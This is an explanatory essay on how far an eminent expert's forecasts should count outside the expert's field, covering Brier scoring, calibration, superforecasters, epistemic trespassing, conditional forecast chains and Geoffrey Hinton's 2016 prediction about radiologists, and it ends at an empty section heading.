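# How much an expert's credentials should count in forecasts outside the expert's field

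## Credentials, forecasts and how accuracy is measured

People who are eminent in one field often make forecasts about another. Physicists have forecast wars, biologists the prices of raw materials, and AI researchers the future of employment. A *credential* is public evidence of competence in a field, such as a degree, a post, a prize or a list of publications. An *out-of-field forecast* is an expert's forecast about a question that another field studies.

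Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of war between two countries within ten years, and a Nobel laureate in physics says 60%. The reader has to decide how far to move from 20% towards 60%. The laureate is careful and well informed, so the forecast should count for something, but a physics prize is not a record of predicting wars. Similar cases are common in public life. Angelo (2026) reports in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says AI will wipe out half of entry-level white-collar work, while the AI pioneer Yann LeCun tells people to listen to economists instead. According to Business Today (2026), LeCun includes himself among the people to ignore.

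### What a credential may signal

A credential can be evidence of factual knowledge, sound reasoning or measured forecasting skill. It is usually good evidence of knowledge but much weaker evidence of forecasting skill, and a lot of confusion comes from treating the three as the same.

Knowledge is the part of expertise most closely tied to the field, and the part an outsider is most likely to lack. Someone who studies Greek politics knows how Greeks feel about the euro and whether a return to the drachma could get through parliament. Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, thought such local knowledge useful for forecasting whether Greece would leave the euro. But more knowledge does not always help. They recall a 1965 experiment in which psychologists who learned more of a patient's life history grew more confident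 in their diagnoses without a matching gain in accuracy.

In principle, reasoning habits transfer between fields more easily than subject knowledge. A physicist who looks for comparable cases and distrusts a first guess can do the same with a question about war. But a degree does not guarantee good habits with probabilities. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, recruited only people with at least a bachelor's degree, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training. A 45-minute module on probabilistic reasoning still made them more accurate over a forecasting year of eight to ten months.

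*Forecasting skill* is the ability to give accurate probabilities, and the only way to measure it is to score forecasts once the outcomes are known. Hardly any credentials are based on such scores. Universities, journals and prize committees judge discoveries and explanations, and they seldom score anyone's predictions. An expert's own confidence is not a substitute for scoring either. Moore and colleagues asked forecasters to rate their expertise on every question they answered, and the ratings were not strongly related to accuracy. A self-rating differs from a doctorate, but it is close to what an audience hears from a self-assured expert in an interview.

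Researchers who study experts also have trouble measuring competence directly. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, would have liked to use something like the board examinations that doctors sit, but they had no such test. Instead, they counted people as experts if they had postgraduate education in a relevant discipline and saw the topic as central to their professional identity. Studies of this kind that compare "experts" with "non-experts" are therefore largely comparing credentials.

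### Scoring a probability

Nobody can check a vague forecast. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, point out that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on context. If the event doesn't happen, forecasters can also claim that it almost did or eventually will. A *probability forecast* leaves less room for vagueness and excuses because it assigns a number between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%) to an event that will clearly have happened or not by a fixed date.

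The most common measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the *Brier score*. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, proposed it for rain forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. One who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

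| Probability given | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Squaring the errors penalizes confident mistakes heavily. More importantly, it means forecasters score best when they say what they really think. If someone correctly believes an event is 70% likely, saying 70% gives an average score of 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% worsens it to 0.25, the same as always saying 50%, and claiming certainty worsens it to 0.30. Brier intended this, because earlier ways of grading weather forecasts had tempted forecasters to game the system. He warned that anyone who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself".

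Brier's original formula adds up the errors for both outcomes (rain and no rain), so it runs from 0 to 2, and every score on a yes-or-no question is double what it would be on the 0-to-1 scale. Mellers and colleagues use that version, in which the 90% forecast scores 0.02 if it rains and 1.62 if it doesn't. Scores from two papers can be compared directly only if they use the same scale. Scores below are on the 0-to-1 scale unless marked otherwise.

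A single score is very little evidence of a forecaster's skill. Mellers and colleagues studied forecasters who were asked in September 2011 whether government forces would be in a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best of them started at about 20%, roughly how often such clashes had occurred in past four-month periods, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed without one. On December 11 a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored worse on that question (1.44 on the 0-to-2 scale) than untrained people working alone (1.31), although training and teamwork both improved accuracy over the tournament as a whole. One famous hit or miss is likewise weak evidence about a distinguished forecaster, because separating skill from luck takes a long run of questions.

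### Calibration and discrimination

A good Brier score requires two abilities. *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person calls events 70% likely, about 70% of them happen. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. Some papers measure it as "resolution" or "refinement".

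Moore and colleagues give an example of calibration without discrimination. In a city where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. A second forecaster says 90% on half the days and 10% on the others, and it rains on nine in ten of the "90%" days and one in ten of the "10%" days. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but can distinguish days when rain is likely from days when it isn't. The first forecaster has a Brier score of 0.25 and the second has 0.09, where lower is better.

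A forecaster can also have perfect discrimination but poor calibration, for example by giving 60% to everything that happens and 40% to everything that does not. A listener who knew this could correct the forecasts by moving them towards 100% and 0%. This would not help with a forecaster who says 50% every day, because that forecast contains no information about any particular day.

Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, and in the tournament it was worst in the most confident forecasts. Forecasters were only slightly overconfident overall. On average, they were 65.4% sure and right 63.3% of the time. But Moore and colleagues found that when forecasters claimed complete certainty, they were right just 84% of the time. These forecasters regularly received their scores, and an expert who has never had that feedback may well do worse. An eminent outsider's flat "this will happen" should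 therefore count for somewhat less on calibration grounds alone.

### The yardsticks an expert should beat

Some questions are easier to forecast than others. Mellers and colleagues note that rain is harder to predict in Philadelphia than in Tucson. A forecaster who scores worse in Philadelphia is therefore not necessarily less skilled. A fair comparison sets a forecaster's score against the score a simple rule would have gotten on the same questions.

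One such rule is to forecast the *base rate*, meaning how often events of that kind have happened in the past. In Brier's small example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who can't tell one occasion from another does best by saying 30% every time, which scores 0.21. Saying "no rain" with certainty every time, because dry weather is more common, would score 0.30. The actual forecasts in the example scored about 0.10, so they contained information beyond the base rate.

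The even cruder *no-change forecast* assumes that the present situation will continue. It does surprisingly well when change is rare. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues compared forecasts from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers with what had happened 25 years later. Only 5 of 42 possibilities had come true, a base rate of 12%. Someone who always answered 0% would have scored 0.12, less than half the score for always answering 50%, without knowing anything about nuclear weapons. For changes to national borders, 9 of 40 possibilities had come true, or 23%, and always answering 0% would have scored about 0.23. A low Brier score therefore shows little about a forecaster's skill until one knows how rare the event was.

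The 12% and 23% base rates were calculated afterwards, so nobody had them in 1988 or 1997. They also depend on which cases one counts. Tetlock and colleagues included only countries that might plausibly build a bomb. If they had added Iceland, Fiji and every other country, the base rate would have fallen towards zero. Choosing the comparison group is a judgement, and it is one place where knowledge of the field can properly change the answer.

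*Trend extrapolation* assumes that a quantity will keep changing at its recent pace. If employment in an occupation has fallen by 1% a year for a decade, the forecast for next year is another 1% fall. Rules this simple are hard to beat. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political experts, reports that algorithms which simply assumed the recent past would continue outperformed the experts. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* cites Morlidge's finding that, across several businesses, half of the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming no change.

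Comparing a physics laureate's forecast of war with the base rate shows how much the forecast adds. If wars of the relevant kind have broken out in about 20% of comparable decades, a forecast of 20% adds nothing. A forecast of 60% implies that the laureate has a great deal of extra knowledge, and it is reasonable to ask what that knowledge is and whether a physicist would have it.

### Superforecasters

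The best-known attempt to find people with measured forecasting skill was a tournament that the US intelligence community's research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ran from 2011 to 2015. According to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock 2016), more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions. IARPA wrote questions on matters such as wars, elections and the euro. It wanted clear outcomes, generally within a year, and tried to leave out events with less than a 10% or more than a 90% chance of happening. Five university-based teams competed. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led, was so far ahead after two years that IARPA stopped funding the other four.

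*Superforecasters* were that project's top performers. After the first year, the researchers put the top 2% by Brier score into five teams of 12 for the second year, and they repeated the selection each year. They chose people only by their scores on earlier questions, not by degrees or posts in foreign affairs.

Experts whom the project consulted disagreed about whether this would work. Some expected the first year's best forecasters to fall back towards the average, as they would if they had been lucky, but Mellers and colleagues found no regression to the mean in the group. In the second year superforecasters scored 0.25 (on the 0-to-2 scale) in the first week of a question, against 0.46 for untrained people working alone, and 0.07 against 0.26 in the last week. Individuals were less stable. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, puts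 the share of superforecasters who kept that status from one year to the next at roughly 70%, and the correlation between all forecasters' accuracy in successive years at 0.65.

It is less clear how much of the superforecasters' edge came from personal ability. From the second year on, they worked in teams with other top performers and made an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for members of ordinary teams. Some of their edge surely came from their teammates and the extra effort. Their record is also on political and economic questions, most of which closed within a year, so it is direct evidence for similar questions but only indirect evidence for a forecast about the middle of the century.

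### Pooled forecasts and weights

A *pooled forecast* combines several people's forecasts, most simply by averaging them. Mellers and colleagues note that pooled predictions are generally more accurate than one person's. This is because if one person guesses too high and another too low, the errors partly cancel.

A forecaster's *weight* is the share their number gets in the pooled forecast, from 0 to 1, with all the weights adding up to 1. A simple average gives every forecaster the same weight. In the example of the war, the reader says 20% and the laureate 60%. If the laureate gets a weight of 0.5, the pooled forecast is the midpoint, 40%. With a weight of 0.25, it is a quarter of the way from 20% to 60%, or 30%. A weight of 0 leaves the reader at 20%, and a weight of 1 means adopting the laureate's 60%. Deciding how far to move towards an expert therefore means deciding what weight to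 give them.

Unequal weights contributed to the Good Judgment Project's success. Its best method gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts and pushed the pooled probability towards 0 or 1. Tetlock and colleagues credit their combined statistical methods with a gain of about 35% over a plain average, but the weights may account for only part of that gain.

Averaging forecasts cancels errors only when the forecasters make different ones. If ten physicists have all read the same book about the coming war, their errors will tend to be in the same direction, and averaging will leave most of the error. Their ten forecasts together may deserve little more weight than one alone.

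## Working out which fields a forecast depends on

Before deciding how much weight to give an expert's forecast, a reader needs to know how much of the question lies outside the expert's field. Often only part of it does. For example, whether two countries go to war within ten years may depend partly on whether one can build a missile that gets past the other's defenses. A physicist may know a lot about the missile but very little about how the two governments would react to it.

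### Epistemic trespassing

In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2019) calls people trespassers if they are competent to judge in one field but pass judgement in another where they lack that competence, as when the chemist Linus Pauling promoted huge doses of vitamin C against cancer. Ballantyne defines a field as a set of questions, which can be much narrower than a university department. An expert in a field has enough of the relevant evidence to answer its questions reliably or responsibly, and enough skill to interpret that evidence well.

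Someone can therefore trespass by lacking the other field's evidence, its skills, or both. A physicist who reasons well from data but knows nothing about the two countries' armies lacks evidence, which a good briefing might supply. A physicist who has read every news report about the dispute but can't tell which ones to believe lacks skills, which take much longer to acquire.

Trespassing is harder to notice on what Ballantyne calls "hybridized" questions, which need evidence or skills from two or more fields. One example is what caused the mass extinction at the end of the Cretaceous period, which paleontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers all study. A geologist who answers it alone is trespassing on the parts outside geology. Most forecasts that interest the public involve hybridized questions.

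Ballantyne argues that experts who realize they are trespassing have a reason to lower their confidence, unless they have a good defense. He considers three defenses and thinks trespassers can rarely rely on any of them.

One defense of forecasting outside one's field is that the other field has nothing relevant to offer. Ballantyne accepts this for astrology, but warns that outsiders are bad at recognizing when a field is worthless. The defense is stronger for forecasting than for most of his examples. If political experts do worse than a rule that extends recent trends, as Collins reports from Tetlock's early work, an outsider loses little by not knowing their predictive methods, but still lacks the facts they know.

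An expert may also say that evidence from their own field settles the question. Ballantyne replies that if it did, the debate would probably be over. This defense is even weaker for forecasts, since hardly anyone has conclusive evidence about a future event.

Ballantyne expects trespassers, experts who judge questions outside their field, to argue most often that their skills *transfer*, or carry over, to the new field. He doubts this mainly because they have no record of good judgement there. If a classical pianist claims to play bebop, listeners should ask to hear some. Forecasters can build a record by letting others score their forecasts, as the superforecasters did. A physicist with a long scored record on questions about war has provided the kind of evidence Ballantyne asks for.

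Some philosophers think Ballantyne is too suspicious of outsiders. They argue that experts have good grounds to cross boundaries more often than Ballantyne allows, because fields overlap and training in one brings competence in part of the next. An outsider's competence then depends on how much the fields overlap on the particular problem. A physicist who has spent twenty years on missile guidance has probably learned something about war from military planners, while one who studies distant galaxies has not, even if the two hold the same degree. This seems right where the fields do overlap, and it means that a person's work is a better guide than the name of their discipline. Looking at the work also helps because a field's own members usually draw its borders and may draw them broadly.

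Experts could help readers by saying which of their claims fall outside their field. In *Epistemic Trespassing and Expert Witness Testimony*, Satta (2022) quotes the philosopher Mikkel Gerken's guideline that when listeners are likely to take an out-of-field remark for expert testimony, the speaker should make clear that it isn't. Satta thinks this is inadequate in court, where he wants expert witnesses to avoid such claims altogether. He describes a Texas trial in which a psychologist and an orthopedic surgeon testified as experts on HIV, and the jury convicted a prisoner of attempted murder for spitting at a guard. In a lecture or an interview, Gerken's guideline would be a big improvement. It works best when the speaker is specific, for example by saying that the missile will probably work and that the rest is an ordinary citizen's guess.

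Ballantyne leaves open how much confidence a trespasser should give up. He suspects that most important questions can't be answered without trespassing, and suggests doing it with colleagues from the other fields. A reader who has only the expert's forecast can do something similar by splitting the forecast into parts and looking for a suitable expert on each.

### Splitting a forecast into steps

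Ballantyne's account supports this. He says modest experts can retreat from a hybrid question to a narrower one inside their field. He also treats claims of the form "if p, then q" as part of the expert's own field when experts in another field have to establish p. A forecast of this kind, made on the assumption that some other event has happened, is a *conditional forecast*.

Forecasts about technology often divide into four steps: whether a technical capability arrives, whether people adopt it, how people and institutions respond, and whether the predicted outcome follows. The reader matches each step to the field that studies it and counts the expert's credentials only for steps in the expert's own field. For the other steps, the reader uses base rates or forecasts by people who study them.

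The rule for putting the pieces back together is:

P(outcome) = sum over scenarios of P(scenario) × P(outcome given scenario)

The scenarios must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility. In the war example, suppose the reader thinks the missile has a 25% chance of working, and that the chance of war is 50% if it works and 10% if it doesn't. The reader's forecast is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.1, or 20%. The laureate, who forecasts war at 60%, turns out to know missiles well and gives this one a 60% chance of working. If the reader accepts that figure completely, the reader's forecast rises to 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34%. The remaining gap comes from the laureate's opinions about governments, and the physics prize is no reason to accept those.

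A single step in a forecast may also depend on several fields. Ballantyne makes this point about free will, where even the narrow question of whether freedom is compatible with determinism draws on several branches of philosophy. Splitting a step further is useful only while it separates what the expert knows from what the expert is guessing.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who later won a Nobel Prize, said that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In remarks quoted by The New Republic, he called it "completely obvious" that within five years deep learning, the kind of AI he helped develop, would do better than radiologists. He allowed that it might take ten, and added that there were plenty of radiologists already.

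The economist Joshua Gans, who was there when Geoff Hinton made the forecast, separates its two parts in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*. The prediction that AI would take over the diagnostic reading of images was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice to stop training radiologists also depended on many things outside it. The difference was hard to see at the time. Gans found the argument compelling, and neither Rich Sutton nor Yoshua Bengio, who were on stage with Hinton, objected. Both are AI researchers, so their silence was little evidence about hospitals.

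Hinton was largely right about how well AI would read images in tests. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and later models that beat radiologists on benchmarks for hundreds of diseases. The models were harder to use in hospitals, because a model's performance could drop by as much as 20 percentage points on data from elsewhere, and most models looked for only one finding in one type of image. So even the forecast about image reading was partly about clinical practice. Mousa was writing in 2025, and newer systems may do better.

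The advice also assumed that regulators and insurers would let the software work alone. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, reports that the US public insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read. According to Mousa, regulators hold software that works without a doctor to much stricter standards, and malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover it. But Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, says that the company Vara received European certification in September 2026 for software that reports on normal breast scans without direct review by a radiologist. The certification covers 32 countries but only one kind of exam, and it came ten years after Hinton spoke. Some hospital managers want to go further. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists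 doesn’t remove risk* quotes the head of New York City's public hospitals, Mitchell Katz, as saying that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now.

Another assumption was that radiologists mostly read scans. Mousa cites a 2012 study in which staff radiologists at three hospitals spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, advising other doctors and teaching. Radiologists who read scans remotely probably spend a larger share of their time on images, so the figure may not apply to the whole profession.

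Finally, Hinton assumed that the number of scans would not grow enough to use up the time saved, but there was already a precedent against this. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images, which made radiologists faster. From 2000 to 2008, the use of imaging per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60%, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. Someone who studied radiology departments could have known this in 2016, but an expert on neural networks had no particular reason to.

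Radiologist employment grew, but only modestly relative to the population. AuntMinnie's *Radiologist pipeline trails increase in training positions* reports a Yale group's count of 34,328 practicing radiologists in the US in 2010 and 38,306 in 2022, a rise of 12%, but only from 11.1 to 11.5 per 100,000 people. The American College of Radiology gives a 17.3% increase between 2014 and 2023. Some employers expanded much faster. Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* reports that the Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew 55% between 2016 and 2025.

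Headcounts are an imperfect measure of demand, because the number of training places limits how many radiologists there can be. Pay and vacancies are better measures. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports an average salary of $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and 7,469 open job postings in May 2026. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) still described radiologists as in demand in November 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects radiology jobs to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

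Following Hinton's advice would have made it harder to replace radiologists who left. Training takes five or six years, so a halt in 2016 would have started to cut the supply of new radiologists around 2021. By 2022, the American College of Radiology reports, 2.5% of radiologists were leaving the workforce each year, more than twice the rate in 2014. A trainee doctor writing in The New Republic knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

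Hinton has since revised the forecast twice. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, as AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists* recounts. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. In June 2026 he called the forecast a bad prediction in an interview for Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He explained that demand for health care is elastic, so cheaper scan reading leads to more scans, and that he hadn't known enough about what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the profession on a former student who didn't much like people and had taken a job that consisted only of interpreting scans.

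He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but says he doesn't know whether there will then be fewer radiologists. This is close to the forecast his credential supported. In the same interview, however, he predicted that AI will replace all call center workers because demand for their work is less elastic. That prediction also depends on a forecast of demand, which he got wrong for radiologists.

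### Multiplying out the chain

Hinton gave no number for job losses, so suppose the outcome to forecast is that the US has at least a quarter fewer radiologist jobs in 2026 than in 2016. The probabilities below illustrate what a careful reader might have estimated in 2016, although hindsight has surely lowered the later ones. Each assumes that the steps above it have happened.

| Step, by 2026 | Field that studies it | Probability |
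|---|---|---|
| AI matches radiologists on tests of image reading | Machine learning | 0.8 |
| AI does as well in ordinary hospitals | Machine learning and clinical medicine | 0.5 |
| Regulators, public programs and insurers let AI read most scans without a radiologist | Health law and policy | 0.3 |
| More scans and other duties don't fill the time saved, and a quarter of the jobs go | Health and labor economics | 0.4 |

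Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.048, or about 5%. Hinton's credential applies fully to the first step and partly to the second. The third and fourth steps lower the answer most, and on those Hinton's opinion deserved about as much weight as any other well-informed person's.

### Missing branches

The chain underestimates the probability of job losses because it contains only one route to them. Even if the law still requires a radiologist to sign every report, AI could make radiologists so fast that hospitals need fewer of them. Jobs could also disappear for reasons that have little to do with AI, such as insurers cutting payments for scans. The rule for combining scenarios needs to include these routes.

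| Scenario by 2026 | P(scenario) | P(a quarter of jobs go, given the scenario) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reads most scans without a radiologist | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.048 |
| AI is as good in hospitals, but radiologists still sign | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.028 |
| AI is never that good in hospitals | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.088 |

The forecast rises from about 5% to about 9%. Multiplying the probabilities along a single chain gives a number that is too low unless the other routes are impossible. Splitting the chain into more steps makes it easier to underestimate, because each extra step lowers the product. Ten steps that are each 80% likely multiply to about 11%.

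The full table can also show how much the expert's view matters. Trusting Hinton completely on the first step, and so raising it from 0.8 to 1, would have moved the forecast only from about 9% to between 10% and 11%. Trusting him completely on the first two steps would have brought it to 19%. Reaching a conclusion anything like "stop training radiologists now" also required strong views about law and economics.

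### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps works only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Readers can easily break this rule when they collect the numbers from different specialists. Suppose a clinical expert, asked only whether AI will read scans well in hospitals, says 0.4, allowing for the chance that AI fails the earlier tests. A health lawyer, asked only whether AI will be reading most scans alone, says 0.12, allowing for the chance that the software never works. A reader who multiplies 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.12 × 0.4 counts the risk of bad software three times and gets 1.5% instead of 5%.

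A shared cause has the same effect. For example, four steps might each be 90% likely if AI progress is fast and 10% likely if it is slow, with fast and slow progress equally likely. Each step then has a 50% chance, and multiplying the four chances gives about 6%. But if progress is fast, all four happen 66% of the time, and if it is slow they almost never do, so the actual chance of all four is about 33%. This matters for any forecast in which several steps depend on how good AI gets, including forecasts of economic growth.

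Dependence can also lower the probability of the outcome. An economist asked in 2016 whether the number of scans would rise sharply might have doubted it, but would probably have said yes if asked to assume that software had made reading them almost free. Success at the first step makes the last step less likely, and Hinton's chain left out this link. It helps to put the questions in order and state the assumption each time. It also helps to estimate the outcome directly, for instance from how often an occupation has lost a quarter of its jobs within ten years, and to look for the faulty step if the two answers are far apart.

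## Scored forecasts by experts inside and outside their own field

Splitting a forecast into steps shows which steps lie inside the expert's field, but not how much more accurate a specialist is than an able outsider on each step. A few researchers have measured the difference by collecting forecasts from both groups and scoring them once the outcomes were known. The specialists' advantage has usually been small, and on some subjects they had none.

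### *Expert Political Judgment*

Philip Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* reports the best-known of these studies. Starting in the mid-1980s, he collected forecasts from 284 experts, including economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. They typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience in their field. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* counts some 28,000 forecasts, and Tetlock has since put the number at about 29,000.

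Most questions offered three outcomes. For example, a government might lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election, or GDP growth might be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts divided ten points among the three outcomes, so a split of 6, 3 and 1 meant probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%.

Tetlock asked specialists to forecast events in their own area and in others, so someone who studied the Soviet Union might also forecast events in Canada. He called the people who answered outside their area "dilettantes", which led some readers to think they were amateurs. Gavin Leech, who wrote the review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) with Misha Yagudin for the research consultancy Arb, went back to Tetlock's book and found that these people also had PhDs and were experts in something else. But most of them were forecasting in a nearby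 area, another part of politics or economics, and nobody tested how a physicist would do.

The specialists struggled to beat the outsiders. According to Collins, expertise in a subject raised forecasters' confidence more than their accuracy. Tetlock said that when experts were 90% confident, the event happened only about 70% of the time (*Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Knowledge at Wharton). Both groups did worse than the trend rules mentioned earlier, and much worse than more sophisticated statistical models. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues note that specialists had trouble beating base rates when forecasting changes of leader or policy and economic indicators.

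Tetlock rejects the common summary of the book, that experts are no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The "chimp" in the study was a rule that gave each of the three outcomes a one-third chance. This rule has no discrimination, but it is well calibrated when the three outcomes are about equally common. Experts beat it slightly, and they did far better than Berkeley undergraduates, whose forecasts Collins calls "truly woeful". In this study, credentials separated people who knew a lot about public affairs from people who knew little, but barely separated specialists from other experts.

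The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), thought the study was also unfair to experts because Tetlock had deliberately chosen difficult and controversial questions. Each one had to pass Tetlock's "don't bother me too often with dumb questions" test, which excluded questions whose answers specialists all knew. Caplan concluded that experts are overconfident about disputed questions, not about the core findings of their fields. Collins adds that the limited answer options kept the chimp from making absurd mistakes, such as forecasting GDP growth of a million percent.

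Caplan's objection is a good one. Specialists know which questions their field has settled, and outsiders may not, so the gap between them could be wider on the questions Tetlock left out. But the objection does little to support specialists' forecasts on the questions the public most wants answered, such as whether a war will start or a government will fall, because those are usually disputed.

The experts also had little reason to try hard. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out that there was no formal competition and Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part. Many experts probably answered without much thought. This might have hurt specialists more than outsiders, because specialists had more knowledge they could have used if they had taken the time. But an expert giving an interview may not spend much longer on a forecast either.

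Style of thinking did predict accuracy. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between "hedgehogs", who know one big thing and apply it everywhere, and "foxes", who know many small things and distrust grand ideas. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination. When events surprised them, foxes changed their minds about 59% as far as they should have, by Tetlock's calculation, and hedgehogs only 19%. A famous outsider who carries one idea from physics or biology into every other subject is behaving like a hedgehog. Hedgehogs also make better television, as Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton, so the experts the public hears from are probably worse forecasters than the average expert.

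Tetlock also tried something close to the splitting method described above. He asked some of the experts to divide a question, such as whether Canada would break up, into many detailed scenarios and give each a probability. Their probabilities for the simple question added up to 1, as they should, but those for the scenarios added up to 1.58 on average, and to 2.09 among the foxes. When the experts then adjusted their numbers to add up to 1, the foxes' forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'. Imagining a scenario in detail seems to make it feel more likely, so readers who split a forecast should use few branches.

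### Nuclear weapons and national borders

Most of Tetlock's questions closed within five years, but a side project on new nuclear powers and changed borders took 25 years to settle. In both 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged 40 possible changes to national borders, including secessions.

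The table gives the average Brier scores, with the no-change forecast for comparison.

| Subject and years ahead | No change | Specialists | Other forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, all periods | 0.08 | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
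| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Borders, all periods | 0.15 | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons were clearly more accurate than the other forecasters. When a country did acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years, specialists had given that outcome an average probability of 72%, and the others 52%. When a country did not, the averages were 9% and 13%. Specialists overestimated the danger less than the others did, although Tetlock and colleagues had expected them to exaggerate it because doing so benefits their careers. When specialists put the chance of a new nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

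In forecasts about borders, specialists' knowledge gave them no advantage over other educated people. They were slightly worse on average, though the difference is too small to mean anything. Both groups beat the no-change rule, so the subject was at least partly predictable.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that nuclear proliferation is better understood than secession. Scientists know what a country needs to build a bomb, but political scientists have no comparable account of what makes a region secede. In 1997, one forecaster identified South Asia and North Korea as the places to worry about, judged that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers, and put North Korea five to ten years away. Judging by the pattern of forecasts, this was common knowledge among the nuclear specialists but not among the others. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea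 did so in 2006.

The study was small, with 13 participants in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Tetlock and colleagues counted four of the 13 and 11 of the 34 as nuclear specialists, and nine of the 34 as border specialists, based on how the forecasters described themselves. In 1988, forecasters said whether a good portion of their career had involved nuclear weapons or strategy. In 1997, they rated their own expertise from 1 to 5 and were told to choose 4 or 5 only if they had written about the subject. One article could be enough to count as an expert, and a person could be a specialist on both subjects.

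There were also very few events to forecast. The specialists' lead on nuclear weapons depends heavily on India, Pakistan and North Korea, two of which appear in both years' questions. The statistical test that found a significant difference treated each country in each period as a separate observation, 126 in all. Forecasts about Pakistan over 10 and 25 years are hardly independent, so the evidence is weaker than the test implies.

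Specialists still did better when Tetlock and colleagues limited the list to countries that did go nuclear, and also when they included Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya. The specialists' advantage therefore didn't depend on easy cases such as Sweden or Brazil, which skeptics can say any reader of a good newspaper could have ruled out. These checks don't show that specialists would have done as well in another 25-year period.

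The 1997 forecasts of nuclear war show how much scores can depend on whether a rare event happens. Nuclear specialists put the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No one used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). When an event is rare and disastrous, a good score over a quiet period is weak evidence that a low forecast was right. The two groups gave almost the same forecasts for the next 50 years (29% and 30%) and 100 years (40% and 42%).

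### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

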